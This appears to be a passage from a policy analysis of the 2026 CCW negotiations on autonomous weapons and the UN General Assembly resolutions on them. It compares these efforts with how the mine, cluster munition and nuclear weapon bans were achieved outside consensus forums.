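The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November and was due to end that Friday. The day before it opened, Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to the practice of letting observer organisations speak. The European Union, the ICRC and campaign groups all attend as observers. Russia did object, and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) described a first day disrupted by the dispute.

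The consensus rule makes such disputes powerful because the parties must also agree on their agenda and rules of procedure, so a state that wants to stop a proposal can delay formal discussion of it. In an interview for Inter Press Service's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules. Delegates met informally all week, which let them work on the mandate despite the objection. In Rauf's view, meeting informally also kept them from reviewing the convention, which was the purpose of the conference.

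Russia was still holding up agreement on the last scheduled day, according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026). The talks ran through the night and ended before five on Saturday morning. Delay hurts supporters more than opponents, who can simply wait, because supporters need a result and will give up more to get one as time runs out.

#### The proposals and the result

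The proposals differed over how long the talks should last and whether they should aim at a binding text. Austria, Ireland and the five other states leading the push wanted a binding protocol negotiated within one year. Peru, whose ambassador had been chosen to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, proposed two years. Britain, France and Germany wanted to leave the legal form open, although France and Germany had joined the October call for a strict mandate. The United States proposed five years of work towards a non-binding text.

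Russia resisted any mandate to negotiate. According to Jurist, Russia repeated its view that existing law already covers these weapons and cited its 2024 paper, in which it argued that the experts must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Israel also opposed binding rules.

The conference gave the experts two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They will meet in March and August 2027 and are to finish in 2028. The parties put off deciding whether the result will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. According to Rauf, the mandate leaves out "negotiate", and Russia insisted on dropping the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions".

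The majority influenced the length of the period, which is the one Peru proposed and is much closer to the one year the seven states wanted than to the five the United States wanted. On legal form, the text follows the British, French and German position, which opponents of a treaty could also accept. Russia prevailed on the verb and on the reference to prohibitions.

The supporters thus made the most progress on the deadline, which required the smallest concession from their opponents. A deadline puts little pressure on a state that can veto whatever the experts produce by then. In September, Russia wanted a group that would only hold discussions, but it has since accepted one that has to draft something. It can still refuse again in 2028 anything it has conceded.

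Both Russia and the United States opposed a treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, and other press reports attributed the failure to Russia. But the Swissinfo article quoted by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, named the United States among the opponents of a negotiating mandate, and the American proposal aimed at a non-binding text from the start. If Russia had given way, the United States would probably have had to block the protocol itself. Under consensus, states that share an objection can let the most determined of them raise it and take the blame.

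### Whether the mandate is progress

The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a "significant step forward" and described the task as beginning to draft an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. Switzerland had an interest in the conference being judged a success, because its ambassador, Julien Thöni, presided over it. The UN's disarmament chief also called the outcome progress. A diplomat who attended told Reuters that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol but that one "remains a possibility".

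The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome disappointing and the lowest common denominator. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) expressed a similar view in its headline and treated the mandate as a two-year extension of the discussions.

The verb "elaborate" in the new CCW mandate is a poor guide to which view is right, because it neither rules out a treaty nor guarantees one. UN bodies often use it for writing treaties. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. But the CCW's 2021 mandate also used the word, for "possible measures", and no instrument resulted.

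The type of document a mandate requires matters more than its verb. The cybercrime committee had to write a convention, whereas the CCW's experts have to write an "instrument", which could be a code of conduct. Losing the words "prohibitions and restrictions" also weakens the mandate, because they would have made the two-tier approach the experts' starting point. But every party accepted the September elements, which still contain prohibitions that supporters can cite when drafting begins.

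The majority sought a protocol within a year and failed to get one. The convention's parties have adopted no new limits on the use of a weapon since 1996, and their last protocol, agreed in 2003, covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war. In 2021 the parties only extended the discussions. The supporters now have an agreed definition, a text to work from and a deadline for the experts, but none of these obliges a producer to change a weapon or a plan.

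Whether the mandate achieves more depends on what its supporters do while it runs. Two years of drafting in Geneva suit a blocking state if they keep the others from starting talks elsewhere, and Rauf expects a separate process only if the 2027 and 2028 talks fail to produce meaningful results. But a fixed end date could help the supporters, because if the talks had failed by then, they could cite that failure when asking hesitant governments to leave.

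But few governments have threatened to leave. Statements like South Africa's September warning against moving the talks reassure hesitant states, but opponents can also take them as a sign that refusing is safe. In the example, a majority that rules out leaving sets p at zero, and then no text that leaves the blocker even slightly worse off can pass. Rauf believes the most committed states are increasingly prepared to pursue rules outside the CCW. If those states began drafting a treaty in 2027, alongside the official sessions, Russia and the United States would have more reason to compromise in Geneva. The drafting states would also have to convince both countries that a good enough CCW text would end the separate effort.

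## What a vote in the UN General Assembly can do

The states that could not get a negotiating mandate in Geneva win votes every year in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The resolutions they pass are recommendations and do not bind any state, including those that voted for them.

### Four effects of a resolution

A resolution can state the opinion of the governments that vote for it. It can order a report or a round of consultations. It can put pressure on another forum such as the CCW, since nearly all of the convention's parties also vote in the Assembly and other delegations can hold them to those votes in Geneva. It can also open treaty negotiations by calling a conference and deciding how it will work.

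A vote to open negotiations would change the most, because it would give treaty supporters a forum that no opponent can block. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates arms exports, at a conference that required consensus. The Assembly adopted the text days later by 154 votes to 3. The treaty that bans nuclear weapons began with an Assembly vote in 2016. The Assembly has not opened negotiations on autonomous weapons.

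Repeated Assembly resolutions can acquire some legal weight. Customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that Assembly resolutions can be evidence of that belief, depending on what they assert and how states voted, and that a series of them can show the belief developing. But the court found that the Assembly's many resolutions declaring the use of nuclear weapons illegal did not prove a customary rule against it, partly because so many states had voted against them or abstained. A state that objects persistently while a rule is forming is generally exempt from it.

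The resolutions on autonomous weapons are weak evidence of a new customary rule because they hardly assert one. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), resolution 80/57, reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, a rule that already exists. It also stressed "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force", which falls short of a duty to keep weapons under human control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), the United States, Russia and Iran asked for votes on the text, and delegations voted separately on eleven of its paragraphs but not on these two, which suggests that opponents could accept both.

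### The votes since 2023

The counts below, from the First Committee in the autumn and the full Assembly in December, give votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 text | 163 in favour | due in December |

Much of the change in these totals comes from attendance. In 2024, Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added five yes votes between the committee vote and the full Assembly vote, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. In 2023, the full Assembly voted on 22 December, and ten fewer states took part than in the committee.

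In the full Assembly, 91 percent of participating states voted yes in 2023, 90 percent in 2024 and 93 percent in 2025. Support has been wide but about the same size since the first vote, although Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch called support for the 2024 resolution "wide and growing".

Sponsoring a resolution takes more commitment than voting yes, and sponsorship has fallen. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) and the campaign's reports on the next two votes list 43 sponsors in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 31 in 2025. The number from the European Union fell from 15 to 6 and then to 4 (Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Malta). Germany, Italy and the Netherlands sponsored only the 2023 text. The Dutch may have stopped because their ambassador was chairing the experts' talks in Geneva from 2024. Most of the other states that stopped sponsoring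 still voted yes.

Few states have voted against the resolutions or abstained, but they include most of the main military powers.

| Full Assembly vote | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| 2024 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | China, Estonia, Fiji, India, Iran, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, Ukraine |
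| 2025 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |

Russia and Belarus have voted no every time, and China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye have always abstained. Human Rights Watch (2024) described China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye, none of which supported the first resolution, as investing heavily in autonomous weapons. India softened its position from a no in 2023 to an abstention in 2024, and in 2025 it neither voted no nor abstained. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) records abstentions by six European states near Russia, but of those six only Poland abstained again in 2025.

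### Why the United States changed its vote

The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 and no in 2025. Its yes votes did not mean that it wanted a treaty. When it explained its position in 2023, it rejected any process parallel to the Geneva talks, according to *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, published by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy.

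In 2024 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution that ordered consultations in New York, the closest the Assembly has come to creating a process on the subject parallel to the Geneva talks. The United States voted against the 2025 resolution even though it asked for less, dropping the consultations and praising the Geneva talks. The wording of the 2025 resolution therefore does not explain the change in the US vote.

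The better explanation is that the Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, opposed a wide range of UN texts. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records that the United States cast the only vote against the resolution supporting the nuclear test ban treaty, and the only vote against a routine resolution, supported by 168 states, on the UN's Disarmament Commission. The administration also had an objection specific to AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies at "centralized control and global governance of AI".

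Israel moved from abstaining to voting no in the same year, and Argentina, whose president is close to Trump, moved from yes to abstaining. American policy changed less in Geneva. The United States had opposed a treaty before 2025, and it still joined the consensus on the experts' report in September 2026.

### Votes and military spending

The American change shifted only one of 177 votes, but the United States accounted for more than a third of world military spending in 2024. SIPRI put the world total that year at $2,718 billion. Of the six states that voted no in December 2025, the United States spent $997 billion, Russia an estimated $149 billion and Israel $46.5 billion. Together, these three spent $1,192.5 billion, or 44 percent of the total.

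Among the seven abstainers, China spent an estimated $314 billion, Saudi Arabia $80.3 billion, Poland $38 billion and Türkiye $25 billion, which adds another 17 percent of world military spending. Belarus, Burundi, Argentina, Iran and Nicaragua would add less than one percentage point in total, and SIPRI has no estimate for North Korea. The 13 states that did not support the resolution therefore cast 7 percent of the votes and accounted for about 61 percent of world military spending.

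Eighteen states voted no or abstained on the 2024 resolution, five more than in 2025, but they accounted for only about 30 percent of spending. The share was higher in 2025 because the United States, with 37 percent of spending, joined this group. The rise was smaller than the American share because India and Ukraine no longer abstained. One government can double this figure by changing its vote, so it is a poor guide to how the majority is doing.

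Spending is also a rough measure of who makes autonomous weapons, because it includes salaries, pensions and fuel. A state can vote for the resolution and still oppose a treaty. Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom have declared against a treaty, but none of them opposed the resolution or abstained. Adding their 8 percent brings the share of spending by states that withheld support from the resolution or oppose a treaty to about 69 percent.

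A General Assembly resolution gives the majority leverage only if other governments care about being outvoted, or if the states that passed it follow up with something else, such as a treaty or a refusal to buy weapons. Governments with large armed forces and their own arms industries are usually the least affected by either kind of pressure.

### What each resolution set in motion

In its 2023 resolution, the Assembly asked the UN secretary-general to collect views for a report on how to deal with autonomous weapons from governments, international organisations, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and companies. It also put the subject on the following year's agenda, so that supporters would not have to argue for its inclusion. The report appeared in 2024 and provided a basis for the next resolution.

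The 2024 resolution convened consultations on the report in New York in May 2025, open to all UN members, observer states, the ICRC, civil society and industry. Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, described their purpose as advancing slow-moving negotiations. Formally, delegates had the narrower task of discussing the report "in full complementarity with" the Geneva experts, including proposals that the experts had not examined in detail. This let delegates take up ethics and human rights, for which the CCW talks had left little room.

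Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) blames the narrow scope on a few heavily armed states that demanded changes to the draft. Those states could not have blocked the draft, but the sponsors accepted the changes, presumably to get their votes or at least their attendance.

The consultations had no power to adopt a text or schedule another meeting. In the next resolution, the Assembly noted them "with appreciation" and only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", without saying who should organise these exchanges. The resolution's paragraph recalling the report and the consultations drew 15 abstentions, more than any other paragraph on which the full Assembly voted separately.

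By 2025 the Assembly's emphasis had moved from creating a process in New York to putting pressure on the CCW talks in Geneva. Resolution 80/57 called on the convention's parties to finish the experts' draft "with a view to future negotiations", and urged more states to join. In 2024 the Assembly had noted the secretary-general's calls to "urgently conclude" negotiations on a binding instrument. In 2025 it noted his calls to "commence" them, along with his remark that the Geneva work was moving in the right direction.

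The paragraph on Geneva was the most divisive in the resolution. In the full Assembly, 138 states voted for it, 5 voted against, and 14 abstained. The paragraph on the challenges raised by new military technology passed by 150 votes to none, with 8 abstentions. Almost the same number of states took part in both votes, so the Geneva paragraph's mild mention of future negotiations probably lost it about a dozen yes votes.

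The experts did finish their text, which nearly 130 countries accepted in September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. But the Assembly can take little credit, because the CCW's parties had already given the experts until 2026, and some opponents of the resolution also wanted the elements completed. The Assembly's call went beyond the existing mandate only in its reference to negotiations, which Russia refused in November.

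The Assembly's First Committee approved the 2026 text by the end of October, Stop Killer Robots reported, about two weeks before the Review Conference opened. The timing helped supporters, because governments arrived in Geneva having just voted, and anyone who wanted a negotiating mandate could cite the support of 163 states. The conference nevertheless ended in a deal that fell well short of the binding ban many governments had sought, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

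A resolution can also lose its effect through repetition. Reaching Critical Will, which has monitored the First Committee for years, calls the committee a "resolution-generating machine" for texts that return with little change. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), on the December morning in 2025 when the Assembly passed the resolution on autonomous weapons, it also adopted or voted on more than 60 other resolutions and decisions from the same committee. A government that voted no could expect its vote to get little attention.

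### Austria's strategy

Austria has led the drafting of the resolutions from the start. One obvious reason for it to go to New York was that many of the states that autonomous weapons might threaten, but that will never build them, lacked a seat or a delegation in Geneva. The joint statement by 70 states in 2022 was the largest cross-regional statement made in any UN discussion of the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems*.

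The Assembly's wider remit was another reason for going there, because it covers the arms races and proliferation that worry most non-producers. Austria also wanted to keep the subject moving while the Geneva talks were stuck. The yearly agenda item gives supporters a fixed date to see how many they are and a reason to consult beforehand. In April 2024, between the first two resolutions, Austria hosted a conference in Vienna attended by more than 140 states. Austria's foreign minister compared the moment there to the one faced by Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb.

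Austria has been careful not to present the Assembly as a rival to the CCW. All three resolutions from 2023 to 2025 acknowledged or supported the work of the CCW's experts. The main advantage of this approach was a larger majority, since states that prefer to negotiate in Geneva, such as South Africa, could vote yes without contradicting themselves.

This caution reduces the sponsors' leverage, because every assurance that the General Assembly will only complement the Geneva talks weakens the threat of a treaty made elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots wanted the Assembly to launch negotiations and argued in 2024 for a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". The Assembly is such a forum, but the sponsors have used it mostly to urge progress in the Geneva talks, where states can block agreement.

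It is hard to judge whether a bolder text would have worked better. It would have lost votes, and a smaller majority might have looked like a setback. But the American vote in 2025 suggests that moderation does not reliably win over the states it is meant to reassure. Austria could also have waited for the experts to finish, so that nobody could accuse it of undermining them. That reason for waiting lapsed in September 2026, but a similar one arose in November, because the experts now have a new mandate until 2028.

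### Where the majority shrinks

In December 2025 the Assembly also voted on two other resolutions on military AI. The votes show how much a resolution's support depends on what it calls for and from whom.

| 2025 resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 |
| Autonomous weapons | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| AI in nuclear command | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 |

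#### Military AI in general

The Netherlands and South Korea, which started the REAIM summits, wrote resolution 80/58 on AI in the military domain. It covers every military use of AI, from logistics to targeting, and asks states only to continue discussions. The Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026 on the secretary-general's report, existing and emerging proposals for norms, and next steps. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) describes the committee's approval as a sign of growing concern about the military use of AI.

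Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China and India voted yes in committee, but neither has supported all the resolutions on autonomous weapons. Australia, Estonia, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom sponsored the text, although they are six of the twelve declared opponents of a treaty on those weapons.

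These states could support it because a general discussion of military AI does not lead to a particular prohibition, and some of them may welcome it as an alternative to one. The vote also committed them to very little. Two months after 167 states voted yes, only 35 countries signed the REAIM summit's declaration, which was also not binding but contained commitments that a government would have to defend at home.

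#### AI in nuclear command

Mexico introduced the resolution on AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, which warn of an attack and carry orders to launch. The Assembly demanded that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems, including those that use AI. The resolution won 49 fewer yes votes in the full Assembly than the general text on military AI. Most of the difference came from abstentions, and only four more states voted no.

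No nuclear-armed state voted yes. In committee, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted no, along with Argentina and Burundi, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The other 29 NATO members all abstained, as did Japan and South Korea. The states that voted no or abstained account for about four fifths of world military spending.

The two sides probably agreed on the principle of human control. In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States declared that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same point. But the Mexican text covered whole communication systems, where AI might filter warnings long before anyone decides to launch. It was also a demand by the Assembly, and it was tied to the elimination of nuclear weapons, a connection that governments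 relying on nuclear deterrence reject. A state that accepted the demand would also have found it harder to refuse an inspection or a follow-up question.

NATO members, Japan and South Korea depend on American nuclear weapons for their defence, and this shaped their position more than AI did. Voting yes would have meant telling the United States how to run those weapons, and voting no would have meant publicly opposing human control. Australia, also a US ally, voted yes, but the list of abstaining states almost exactly matches NATO's membership.

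These allies have supported the resolutions on autonomous weapons because none has yet required them to choose whether to open treaty negotiations over American objections. Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom could all vote for a text that expressed support for the Geneva talks. A resolution opening negotiations would present them with the same choice as Mexico's did. Some would vote yes, since Belgium, Ireland and Norway have led on the subject in Geneva, but the 2025 totals are little help in estimating how many. Ireland, which is outside NATO, voted for the Mexican text, while Belgium and Norway abstained.

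The nuclear text states a rule, unlike the resolutions on autonomous weapons, but it would also be poor evidence of customary law. The International Court of Justice has held since 1969 that a new customary rule should rest partly on the practice of the states whose interests the rule specially affects. For AI in nuclear command, those are the nine nuclear-armed states. Their declarations that people will control the decision to launch would be better evidence than a resolution that none of them supported.

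## How mines and cluster munitions were banned without the largest producers

Governments that could not get bans through the CCW negotiated separate treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel joined neither treaty, but Britain, France and several other states that had made or stocked the weapons joined both. A similar effort produced a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

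### The mine ban, 1996 to 1997

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on or comes near it. Armies laid these mines to protect their positions, but they stayed in the ground after the wars ended. Estimates of the harm were rough. Rutherford's *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (2000) puts the toll at more than 24,000 deaths a year, most of them civilian.

On 3 May 1996, the parties to the CCW agreed on a stricter version of its protocol on mines. Mines now had to be detectable, and armies had to fence and mark their minefields or use mines that destroyed themselves. But armies could still lay mines, and more than 40 states already wanted a total ban. Maslen and Herby (1998), who later took part in the treaty negotiations for the ICRC, describe widespread dismay at the result in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*. As the CCW conference closed, Canada said it would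 host a meeting of states that favoured a ban.

Fifty states, including the United States, took full part in that meeting in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. In his closing speech, Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet drafted. The invitation surprised the delegations. Only about 50 governments had publicly supported a total ban, and most diplomats thought the new protocol was as strict as any agreement could be at the time.

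Austria circulated a first draft within weeks. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's website lists ten states in the core group that promoted the treaty: Austria, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. On 10 December the General Assembly urged states to conclude a ban as soon as possible. Ten states abstained and none voted against. The website counts 155 votes in favour, while Maslen and Herby count 157. The United States sponsored the resolution (Velin 1997, *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*) but then refused to join the treaty.

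Austria revised its draft treaty after meetings in Vienna and Bonn that more than 100 governments attended. In June 1997, 97 of the 156 states at a conference in Brussels signed a declaration supporting a comprehensive ban on using, stockpiling, producing and transferring anti-personnel mines. Only states that had endorsed this declaration could vote in the final negotiations, which opened in Oslo on 1 September. A government that disliked a total ban had to endorse one before it could vote against any part of it. China, India and Russia stayed away or only observed.

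The rules in Oslo allowed two thirds of the participants to decide when they could not reach consensus. Velin counted 90 participants and 32 observers, and reports that the conference never voted. Its chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, judged which side had the majority and moved on. The rule still shaped the outcome, because changing the Austrian draft over objections required the support of two thirds. African states made up about a third of the participants and, as a group, wanted a ban without exceptions. Some of them, such as Angola and Mozambique, were among the most heavily mined countries in the world.

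The United States announced only on 18 August that it would take part. It asked to keep using mines in Korea, to be able to withdraw from the treaty if attacked, and to have a long delay before the rules applied. It also wanted to keep a weapon that scatters anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together. The draft allowed anti-tank mines with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine if someone tampers with it, so American delegates proposed that an anti-personnel mine "near" an anti-tank mine should count as such a device. One negotiator objected that this would only change what the anti-personnel mine was called.

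Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of these requests. Canada's prime minister telephoned President Clinton to discuss dropping all of them except the delay. According to Maslen and Herby, the conference considered a transition period open to every state, but the United States found it insufficient. It withdrew at the end of the conference because, in Velin's account, it knew it would lose a vote. Delegates told her that China and Russia would not sign any clear ban, so a weaker text could at best have added the United States as a signatory.

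The conference accommodated other concerns more readily. The first draft gave states one year to destroy their stocks, and the final text gave them four. States have ten years to clear their minefields and can ask for more. They may keep a small number of mines for training. Verification is light, since each party mainly reports on itself, although a majority of the parties can send a fact-finding mission. Campaigners accepted this, Rutherford writes, to attract more members. These provisions apply equally to every party, whereas an exception for Korea would have let a few parties keep using a weapon the others had given up.

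The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September 1997. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty* gives the usual figure of 122 states that signed in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December, although Maslen and Herby count 121.

Many signatories had made mines. According to a 1999 survey by campaigners that Rutherford quotes, eight of the twelve biggest producers and exporters of the previous thirty years signed and stopped production: Belgium, Bosnia, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom. South Africa, once the main producer in Africa, had banned them in February 1997.

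Britain's change of policy was the most abrupt. In January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, visited minefields in Angola with the British Red Cross and called for a ban, which the British government opposed. The Labour Party, which had promised a ban, won the election that May. The new government at first reserved the right to use mines in exceptional circumstances, then gave up that right. Rutherford gives the princess and the charities she worked with much of the credit. The election probably mattered more, but her death on 31 August, the day before the Oslo conference opened, brought the negotiations far more press attention.

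### Cluster munitions, 2006 to 2008

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters many small explosives, called submunitions, over an area. Some fail to explode and then endanger civilians as mines do. Israel fired about four million submunitions into southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006, and up to one million did not explode, according to UN figures cited in the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*.

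At the CCW's Third Review Conference that November, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden proposed negotiating a binding instrument on cluster munitions. The most detailed account of what followed is John Borrie's *Unacceptable Harm* (2009), which draws on more than 90 interviews. Borrie, a former New Zealand diplomat, attended many of the meetings, and Norway paid for his research.

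In March 2006 Borrie told a group of diplomats that the worst outcome would be a mandate only to discuss the subject. He argued that it would keep them in the CCW for years, and that opponents would accuse any outside effort of undermining the official one. He advised them to let opponents know that they would go elsewhere if that was all they were offered. The Irish and Swedish representatives objected strongly because they did not want to weaken the CCW.

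The Review Conference ended much as Borrie had feared. In the final week, Britain presented a text it had worked out with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The text provided for one more expert meeting, on how existing law applied. The conference accepted the text, but Mexico dissociated itself from the result.

The CCW's weak mandate did not keep every state in that process, because Norway had prepared an alternative. It had already suspended the use of its own cluster munitions, and its diplomats had spent months talking with likely partners over informal lunches. On the second-to-last day its foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that Norway would host a conference to begin work on a ban. The American delegation said it was disappointed, while Human Rights Watch's *Norway Opens Way Cluster Munition Treaty* (2006) quotes one of the organisation's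 directors calling the announcement "a watershed moment".

In Oslo on 22 and 23 February 2007, 46 states promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. According to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Oslo Conference February 2007*, the treaty was to prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". States with stockpiles could join because each could assume that its own weapons were acceptable. Norway particularly wanted Britain to attend, because the Norwegian foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, thought its presence would make it harder to call the effort hostile to NATO. Britain came, although its foreign secretary wrote beforehand that she did not want a process parallel to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

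Over the next fifteen months the organisers made the states that wanted exemptions justify them. Several of these states owned submunitions that were supposed to destroy themselves if they failed to explode on impact. At a conference in Vienna in December 2007, a Norwegian government scientist and two campaigners presented a study of how one such type, the M85, had performed in Lebanon. Borrie judged that the study ended the argument that self-destruct devices made cluster munitions safe enough. Some officials complained about the sample size but never produced evidence that persuaded the others.

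The final negotiations took place in Dublin in May 2008. States that owned cluster munitions wanted exemptions and time to adjust, while most African and Latin American states wanted neither. On 28 May the chairman, the Irish ambassador Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, presented a complete text and refused to reopen it, except to add one word for Lebanon, which had threatened to reject it. The text gave states no transition period in which to keep using the weapons. On 30 May the 107 participating states adopted it without a vote.

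#### What the definition left out

The treaty does not count a weapon as a cluster munition if it contains fewer than ten submunitions, each of which weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and attack a single target, and has electronic devices for self-destruction and self-deactivation. The German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS, artillery shells made to destroy armoured vehicles, meet all these conditions. The drafters set the conditions to protect civilians from the indiscriminate harm that cluster munitions had caused, and so exempted a few costly weapons that find their own targets.

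#### Fighting alongside states that stayed out

Many of the states in Dublin expected to fight alongside American forces that might use cluster munitions. The treaty forbids members to help anyone else use them, so a soldier who planned a joint operation might have broken it. Article 21 therefore allows members to take part in military operations with states outside the treaty, despite the main prohibitions. Members still may not use cluster munitions themselves, or expressly request their use when the choice of munitions is theirs alone. They must also try to discourage other states from using them.

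On the last afternoon, campaigners tried to replace "notwithstanding" with "without prejudice to", to make clear that the prohibitions came first. Canada's chief delegate said the clause was a "red line", and Britain also refused to change it. O'Ceallaigh feared that any amendment would lose him the support of the African and Latin American states. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch called the process manipulated, but he told Borrie he expected the clause to make no humanitarian difference.

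Canada and Britain got their exception in Dublin, although the United States had been refused one in Oslo in 1997. One reason is that other states cared about the same problem, including Norway and New Zealand, which were leading the process. Another is that Canada and Britain were likely to sign once they had the clause, whereas many delegates in Oslo doubted that the United States would ever sign. A state's bargaining power in such talks seems to depend on whether the others believe a concession will get it to sign.

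#### The producers that joined

Britain, France and Germany decided during the Dublin conference to give up their cluster munitions. In eighteen months Britain had gone from drafting the weak CCW mandate to promising to destroy its stockpile. Borrie writes that the banned types were a significant part of some countries' ammunition and would take time and money to replace. Many of these governments had joined the process without expecting the ban to cover their more modern weapons. Japan also had a large stockpile and regarded the weapon as important for repelling an invasion, but it ratified the treaty in 2009.

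States without the weapons pushed for a complete ban, and states that had them helped shape both treaties by obtaining most of the exceptions. But the producers most determined to keep cluster munitions never joined the negotiations to ban them. Borrie names Brazil, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Poland, Russia and the United States as the major producers and owners outside that treaty.

The Oslo process also affected the CCW, where delegations had again failed in November 2007 to agree on a strong mandate, according to Human Rights Watch's *CCW Only Oslo Process Can Deliver Cluster Bomb Ban* (2007). Borrie believes that the CCW's parties would not have negotiated on cluster munitions at all without it. Those negotiations failed in November 2011, according to a Human Rights Watch statement (2011). By then most supporters of a ban had the treaty they wanted, and some feared that a weaker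 protocol would make the banned weapons look legitimate again. The outside treaty thus led the producers to negotiate in the CCW but left its own members with little reason to compromise there.

### The nuclear ban of 2017

The campaign against nuclear weapons copied much of this method, but it used the General Assembly to open negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons Adopted* (2017) traces the process to a conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons hosted by Norway in 2013. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to negotiate "a legally binding instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Nuclear Weapons* (2017).

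The nuclear-armed states and most of their allies did not take part in the negotiations, and the Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend. According to PassBlue's *At the UN, a New Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons Is Adopted* (2017), the conference's president announced on 7 July 2017 that the text had passed by consensus, but the Dutch delegation asked for a vote so that it could vote no. The treaty was adopted by 122 votes to one, with Singapore abstaining. In the CCW, the Dutch objection alone would have blocked it.

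No nuclear-armed state voted for the nuclear weapons ban treaty. South Africa voted for it, but had dismantled its six bombs more than 25 years earlier. The nuclear-armed states and their allies dismissed the treaty as irrelevant and even potentially dangerous (Sanders-Zakre, *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted*, 2017).

| | Mines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum that had stalled | CCW, May 1996 | CCW, November 2006 | Conference on Disarmament, since 1996 |
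| Opening of the process | Ottawa, October 1996 | Oslo, February 2007 | General Assembly vote, December 2016 |
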